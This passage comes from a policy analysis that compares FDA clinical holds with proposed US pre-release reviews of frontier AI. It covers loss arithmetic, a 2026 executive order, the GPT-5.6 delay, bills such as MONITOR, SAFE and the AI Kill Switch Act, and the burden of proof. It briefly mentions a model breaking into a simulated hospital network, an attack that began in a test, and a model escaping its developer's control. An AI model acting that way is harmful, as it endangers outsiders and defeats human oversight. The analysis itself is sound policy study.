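and $N$ drops out. In the example, the average risk from proceeding is one in a million per user and the benefit is one in 400,000, so proceeding is better whether the model has 12,000 users or 1.2 billion.

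This counts against two popular arguments: that the government should delay a release just because it is large, and that a delay does too much harm just because many people are waiting. Both leave out one side of the comparison.

Scale does affect how much a government should spend on the review, since testing a model costs about the same however many people will use it. A $10 million review would cost about $167,000 per subject in a 60-person trial, but less than a cent per user for a model with 1.2 billion users. So scale is a good reason for a thorough review, and perhaps for hiring enough people to finish it quickly.

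### Losses that do not cancel

The cancellation holds only if harm and benefit grow at the same rate and reach the same people, and if someone can stop the harm.

Publishing a model's weights removes the last condition. Suppose the same number of people used an open-weight version and the flaw kept injuring them at the same rate for 24 months. The average harm from proceeding would rise from 1,200 injuries to 28,800, while a month's delay would still lead to 3,000. Waiting would then be better if another month of testing had more than about a 10% chance of revealing the danger. Many users would stop using a model that was hurting them, so 24 months of harm is more realistic for deliberate misuse. A patient's death during a delay is also irreversible, but the figure of 3,000 already includes such deaths.

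Harm to outsiders may not grow with the number of users. If the hosted example also included a 4% chance that someone uses the model in an attack that seriously injures 100,000 outsiders, this would add 4,000 injuries on average, bringing the total to 5,200. A month's delay would then prevent more harm than it caused, if a month were enough to prevent those injuries.

Cutting the release to 120 million users would make the comparison worse. The benefit would fall to 300, but the average harm would fall only to 4,120, because one attacker is enough to cause the harm. The totals also don't show that the injured outsiders may get none of the benefit.

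Averages are a poor measure of extreme losses because they count a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths as equivalent to 1,000 certain deaths. Hospitals can treat 1,000 badly injured people spread across a country. If a million arrived in the same week, many would die of injuries that doctors could ordinarily treat, so the harm per victim would increase. A society might never recover from the most extreme losses, and there might be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

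One objection is that this argument could justify delaying almost any new technology, because people can nearly always imagine a tiny chance of disaster. A regulator therefore needs evidence of a particular danger, such as a test in which the model broke into a realistic copy of a hospital network. Such evidence will not establish how likely a disaster is, but it does distinguish the model from ordinary software such as a word processor.

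### Silence with and without a review

The value of $p$ at the deadline depends on why the regulator is silent. Suppose 400 of every 10,000 models are dangerous, and a full review catches 300 of them without wrongly stopping any safe ones. The other 100 pass along with 9,600 safe models, so a model that has passed has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, which is the figure in the table, and proceeding is right.

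If the reviewers never examined the model, the chance is still 4%, and proceeding would injure 4,800 people on average. Delaying for a month to review it would prevent three-quarters of those injuries, or 3,600, but lead to 3,000 others. Proceeding at the deadline is therefore worse than delaying when no review has taken place, although it gives a good result after a full review.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity. A company could also make an unfinished evaluation more likely by filing when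 the reviewers were busiest.

A default to proceed is therefore safer if the regulator has to certify that it has finished its review, or can extend the clock once for a stated reason. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because an understaffed agency would use every extension, and without a final deadline it could delay a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

### The executive order of 2 June

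President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, also uses a thirty-day period. It required several agencies to design a voluntary framework within sixty days. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to thirty days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

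The match with the FDA's thirty days is partly the result of bargaining. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

The order has no default like the FDA's, because a developer never has to wait for the government to let a deadline pass without objecting. It also gives officials no new power to stop a release if they find something alarming. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that there is no penalty for staying out, but that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in form but says it creates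 a substantial administrative process, including a review window managed by the government.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June, before government agencies had finished designing the framework, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

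OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or the launch to be limited to about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) also reported that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government".

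The limited preview began on 26 June. The Commerce Department's centre did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

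Thirteen days is shorter than the FDA's clock, although the month of earlier meetings makes the whole process longer. The lack of a formal decision is a bigger difference. A sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold. But if the White House says it has not delayed anything, a company has no decision to challenge, and the public has no official explanation of what the danger was or why it had passed.

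### The bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act is the closest of the main bills to the IND. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The NSA would have thirty days, with a possible thirty-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to deploy the model, but they could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

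This applies the default from small trials to releases of any size. The extension would help when reviewers are merely late, but a developer could still release a model that nobody had finished examining. Based on the figures above, that is the worst situation in which to let a release proceed by default.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a court decide whether to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private version that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. Only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. This resembles merger law, where the government also has to go to court. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the department of an imminent danger.

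By early December, three stronger proposals had followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on 3 December.
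- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or public use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
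- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers, as MONITOR does, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July version of FRONTIER was mainly about disclosure. It would have required developers to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before or when they deployed it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

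| Design | Clock and default | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Up to 30 days of voluntary access; the developer may release at any time | The developer | In force |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days plus a possible 30; the developer may deploy if the government misses its deadline | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | In House committees |
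| Anthropic's draft | Release goes ahead unless a court stops it | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| MONITOR | No release without approval | A new Commerce Department regulator | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI | Models must meet federal standards before use | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER, as revised | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | A new Commerce Department regulator | Revision of a July bill |

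MONITOR avoids the problem of unexamined models because the developer cannot treat the regulator's silence as permission. But an understaffed regulator could then hold up every new model. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. If models last the estimated 10 to 15 months, the best models at the start of the delay would probably be out of date before the standards applied to them.

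According to the text on congress.wiki, an older Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, would ban anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the requirements of a federal evaluation programme. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers stopping a system after release. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Incidents during structured testing would not count, so the bill would apparently not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

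On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The number of customers would not matter to that wait, because the danger would come from the developer's own use of the model. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

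None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan bills but expects divided government to leave their scope and timing uncertain.

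### Who has to prove what

Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides. Under the clinical hold, the sponsor must produce the evidence, and the FDA can stop the study if there is too little to assess the risks. To get marketing approval, the sponsor must also persuade the FDA. MONITOR would put developers in roughly the position of a sponsor seeking approval, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge.

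Comparing the losses gives a rough standard of proof. Waiting is better when the chance of danger exceeds $C/H$, which in the mass-release example is 3,000 divided by 120,000, or 2.5%. A judge who could halt a model only when serious harm was more likely than not would let through many models that were worth delaying.

Anthropic's draft may set a lower bar, since it refers to a "foreseeable, near-term risk" and a judge might find that a 5% chance of disaster is foreseeable. But the government would need evidence of that risk, and its case would be weak if the developer had done few tests. Under a clinical hold for missing information, the trial waits until the company supplies that information, which the company can usually do more easily than anyone else.

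The draft also requires that the threatened harm exceed $1 billion in damage, or include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and that it come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The July text of that bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), used the same figures for a "catastrophic risk" and required the harm to come from a single incident.

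These definitions mostly leave out harm that falls on users one at a time, such as bad advice to people in crisis, even if thousands of people suffer it. They concentrate on attacks and loss of control, which can harm people who don't use the model and may be irreversible. That is a sensible limit on a power to delay releases, because a large number of users does not simply cancel out when these losses are weighed. Legislators would have to address the other harms separately.

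### What past drug delays cost

Critics of an FDA for AI have good evidence that slow reviews can kill people, such as the late arrival of beta blockers in the United States. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting targets for faster reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They gave 56,000 years as an extreme upper bound on the life lost to drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

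These numbers support fast reviews and enough staff to carry them out, but not letting a company proceed when the deadline passes, because a company whose drug the FDA had not reviewed in time still could not sell it. Deadlines can also encourage hasty approvals, even when a company cannot proceed without one. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it, but a larger study that Carpenter and others published in 2012 found a similar pattern.

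Delaying an AI model usually harms its users less than delaying a drug harms a patient without treatment. People waiting for GPT-5.6 could still use GPT-5.5, so for 13 days they lost only the difference between the two. Defenders of open weights ask regulators to count only the risk a new model adds, and the same reasoning applies to its benefits. The difference may still be large for some users. OpenAI objected that the government's process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and the number of flaws Mozilla found with Mythos suggests that this does real harm.

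Early access for defenders reduces that harm but doesn't eliminate it. A partner list of 20 companies leaves out most hospitals and small software projects, which may have the weakest defences. They benefit only when a partner fixes software they use.

### Unclear standards, political misuse and large firms

OpenAI could not have looked up the standard GPT-5.6 had to meet, because the agencies were still writing the framework. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had shared draft standards with the leading developers by 27 July but that no draft was public at the end of the month. A company cannot prepare for a standard it does not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied it fairly.

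Published grounds like those for a clinical hold would answer much of this complaint. They would still leave a good deal to judgment, since "unreasonable" risk is imprecise even for drugs. FDA reviewers have decades of earlier cases to guide that judgment, whereas AI regulators would start with few. AI regulators could partly make up for this by publishing the tests they intend to run, except for details that would help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass.

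Officials who can delay releases could also use that power against companies they dislike. The FDA's history shows that procedure is only a partial defence. In 2011 the Secretary of Health and Human Services overruled the agency's decision to let people of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her in 2013, calling the restriction politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. Campaigners had first petitioned the FDA for wider access some twelve years earlier.

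Anthropic's proposal to require a judge's order answers this objection best, though it would be slower. The objection applies more strongly to SAFE, because the Commerce Secretary is a political appointee, whereas a clinical hold usually comes from a career official. But the danger would remain even if no statute granted the power. The GPT-5.6 episode took place under an order that ruled out compulsory preclearance. If officials will pressure companies anyway, a law that makes officials give reasons and answer to a court would probably restrain them more than the present arrangement does.

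The last objection is that reviews favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and staff with security clearances. Some proposals try to exempt small developers. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover developers of very large models only if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the Act would apply only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

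Such thresholds spare most start-ups the paperwork, but they also exempt a small company that produces a dangerous model cheaply. They also don't help small customers. When the government helps choose which companies get a model first, those companies may gain an advantage over competitors that have to wait. A thirty-day limit would keep that advantage short, and choosing partners by published security criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, but companies with early access would still have some advantage.
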